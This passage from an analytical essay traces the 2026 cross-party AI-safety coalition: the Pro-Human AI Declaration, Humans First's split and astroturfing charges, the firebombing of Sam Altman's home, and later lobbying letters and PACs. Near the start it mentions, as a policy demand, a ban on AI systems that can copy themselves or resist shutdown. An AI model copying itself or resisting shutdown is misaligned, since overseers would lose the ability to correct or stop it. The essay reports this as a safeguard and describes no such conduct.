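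Both sides get specific measures. Parents get tests for chatbots, and safety advocates get the off-switch and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The vaguest principles are mostly under the heading on concentrated power. The text opposes monopolies without saying whether governments should break up companies, tax them or regulate them like utilities. This is awkward for McCoy's argument that unaccountable corporate power is the problem behind all the others, because if he is right, the signers agree most about the problem they are least able to turn into a demand.

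The declaration also leaves out several of the demands that have caused the most trouble. It doesn't mention data centers, copyright or whether Congress may override state laws, and on employment it asks only for "democratic support" for AI's role in transforming work. The text SAG-AFTRA signed therefore gives performers no control over whether AI is trained on their work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO, endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own list, including collective bargaining rights and copyright protection. The institute's version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says that all signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so none of them has promised to support any of the 33 in a bill.

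The Future of Life Institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters found 80 percent in favor of its general approach and 10 percent in favor of a fast, lightly regulated alternative. Support for individual principles was also high, with 77 percent against exploiting children's emotional attachment to AI and 69 percent for the superintelligence ban. But the institute described the alternative as letting markets decide "what works", which few people would choose over protecting children and privacy. It also didn't ask respondents which principles they would give up.

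The institute has done more than collect signatures. According to Hardin's release, it would spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, aimed at people who already feel AI's effects. Five days after the declaration came out, the institute announced that it would help Florida's state agencies train crisis counselors and collect reports of harm from companion chatbots. Neither project would do much to prevent a catastrophe directly. The institute also signed the European letter that asked for fundamental rights assessments, so it has a better record than most safety groups of helping with other people's problems.

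### Humans First and its two wings

Humans First was supposed to turn this kind of agreement into a popular movement. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* show, told Transformer that he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety. Two of the center's staff incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money. McCoy ran its left-wing coalition, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who had helped arrange the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol, ran the right-wing one. Allen himself didn't believe AI would ruin humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a movement.

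In March the group held town hall meetings around the country. About 75 people came to one in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Spitfire News noted that nearly everyone there raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported a Florida bill that critics feared would lead companies to check everyone's identity documents. The bill, backed by Governor DeSantis, would have required a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. Spitfire News also distrusted the left's partners in the group, since Republican officials would enforce any law that left-wing members helped to pass.

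A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the original plan was fine on paper but "just wasn't going to work" because the left and right use different language and organize differently. Allen left because he wanted to stay outside both parties. The left-wing coalition was to become a separate organization, but by August McCoy had left and it still had no announced director.

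### Testing for models, rallies against data centers

The conservative version acted quickly. On May 18, more than 60 allies of President Trump signed its letter asking him to require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous frontier models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) notes that even officials who liked testing had backed away from government approval. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signers included Bannon, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and a member of the Future of Life Institute. They compared advanced AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which governments already control.

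Safety advocates badly wanted this provision, and people with a very different outlook were asking for it too, but they didn't get it. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump's order of June 2 asks companies to submit their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the original proposal had given the government 90 days. The White House had postponed the signing on May 21, three days after the letter, over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed government testing but still wanted a compulsory review with the power to block a release.

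In July, Humans First turned to data centers. It staged 142 demonstrations, according to *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026). In Hernando County, Florida, which had already approved a one-year moratorium, protesters wanted a permanent ban. A Transformer reporter visited a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Few knew anything about Humans First except its name. On the day of the protest, a journalist told the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, about Kremer's part in January 6. Some progressives had written to Spaziani beforehand, worried that the group stood for things they opposed, but she wanted to talk about the data center.

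Leicht's fear of movement capture looks partly justified. A group that began inside a safety organization was soon drawing crowds to protest local construction, and it next planned a bus tour against data centers. Kremer was still arguing for AI safety in Congress that month, so the group hadn't dropped its original cause. But the people in Kenilworth hadn't come out for model testing, and she couldn't truthfully present their protest to a senator as support for it.

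### The astroturfing charge

Leicht had also warned that opponents would dismiss a donor-built movement as fake. Within weeks, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel did so in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier. He called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has funded much AI safety work. He included the New Orleans meeting in the accusation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the essay in a post that got more than 21 million views, and Musk called it "troubling".

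The relaunch didn't satisfy these critics. In June, Berrien reported in *Fake MAGA?* that the group's website used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. A strategist also claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

Allen replied to NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged". The Center for AI Safety said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, although Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in that movement, had given the center more than $10 million. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind the foundation. That may be true, but Humans First's loan came from an organization Moskovitz had helped fund. By August, the group hadn't repaid the loan, and Kremer wouldn't say how much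 it was.

The charge is fair about the group's origins but wrong about the protesters. Organizers told reporters about the Center for AI Safety when asked, but a group that claims to speak for ordinary people should publish the size of its loan. The residents of Kenilworth had been going to council meetings before Humans First arrived. The group invited local groups to join its day of protest, so the 142 demonstrations are a much better measure of opposition to data centers than of support for Humans First.

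Transformer reports that the accusation seems to have played a significant part in the decision to relaunch, which ended the cross-party experiment. There is less evidence that it spread to the public, since most of the criticism stayed on social media and in private conversations in Washington. But those conversations included people close to the president, whom Humans First most needed to persuade.

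### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house before dawn on April 10, 2026. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, with no reported connection to him, on suspicion of shooting at the house and released them pending investigation.

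PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory language from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Leicht had predicted this kind of blame by association. But people who worked on AI mostly condemned the attack, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram applauded it. Safety advocates who join a broader opposition may be blamed for its anger as well as for their own warnings.

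The attack had no visible effect on legislation. In the next four months, Illinois enacted its frontier safety law almost unanimously and House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Legislators may have hesitated in private or written weaker bills, but no one has identified a provision that changed because of the attack.

### Letters with demands

By the fall, the coalition was making more specific demands. On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders calling for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that states could add to. About half the signatories were safety groups. The others included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and all of them endorsed the claim that advanced AI poses "catastrophic and plausibly existential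 risks".

This counts against Leicht, who expected the popular causes to push catastrophic risk aside. The letter put the chatbot rules for children near the end, among "other important measures". It also went further than the declaration by telling senators what a bill must contain. In June, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project had both attacked the idea of trading audits for preemption, and now they asked for audits without preemption. However, no union, artists' organization or data center group signed. The allies who accepted the safety advocates' priorities were mostly professional advocacy groups, which can agree on a letter more easily than a loosely organized public can.

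Guardrails Action went further in that direction. Check My Ads published a letter to Senate leaders opposing preemption that lists the group alongside the Communications Workers of America, Food & Water Watch and several musicians' organizations. On October 7, Guardrails Action warned politicians in another letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Carrying out that threat would require more of a coalition than issuing a declaration, because its members would have to turn up and vote.

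The same morning, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, announced that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed. The similar names don't prove that the two Guardrails groups are connected. Leading the Future had far more money, so the advertisements alone were unlikely to frighten many candidates. But Guardrails Alliance had also been rallying technology workers. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that after pressure from such workers, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently pulled $25 million out of Leading the Future, about 20 times what Guardrails Alliance planned to spend on the three races.
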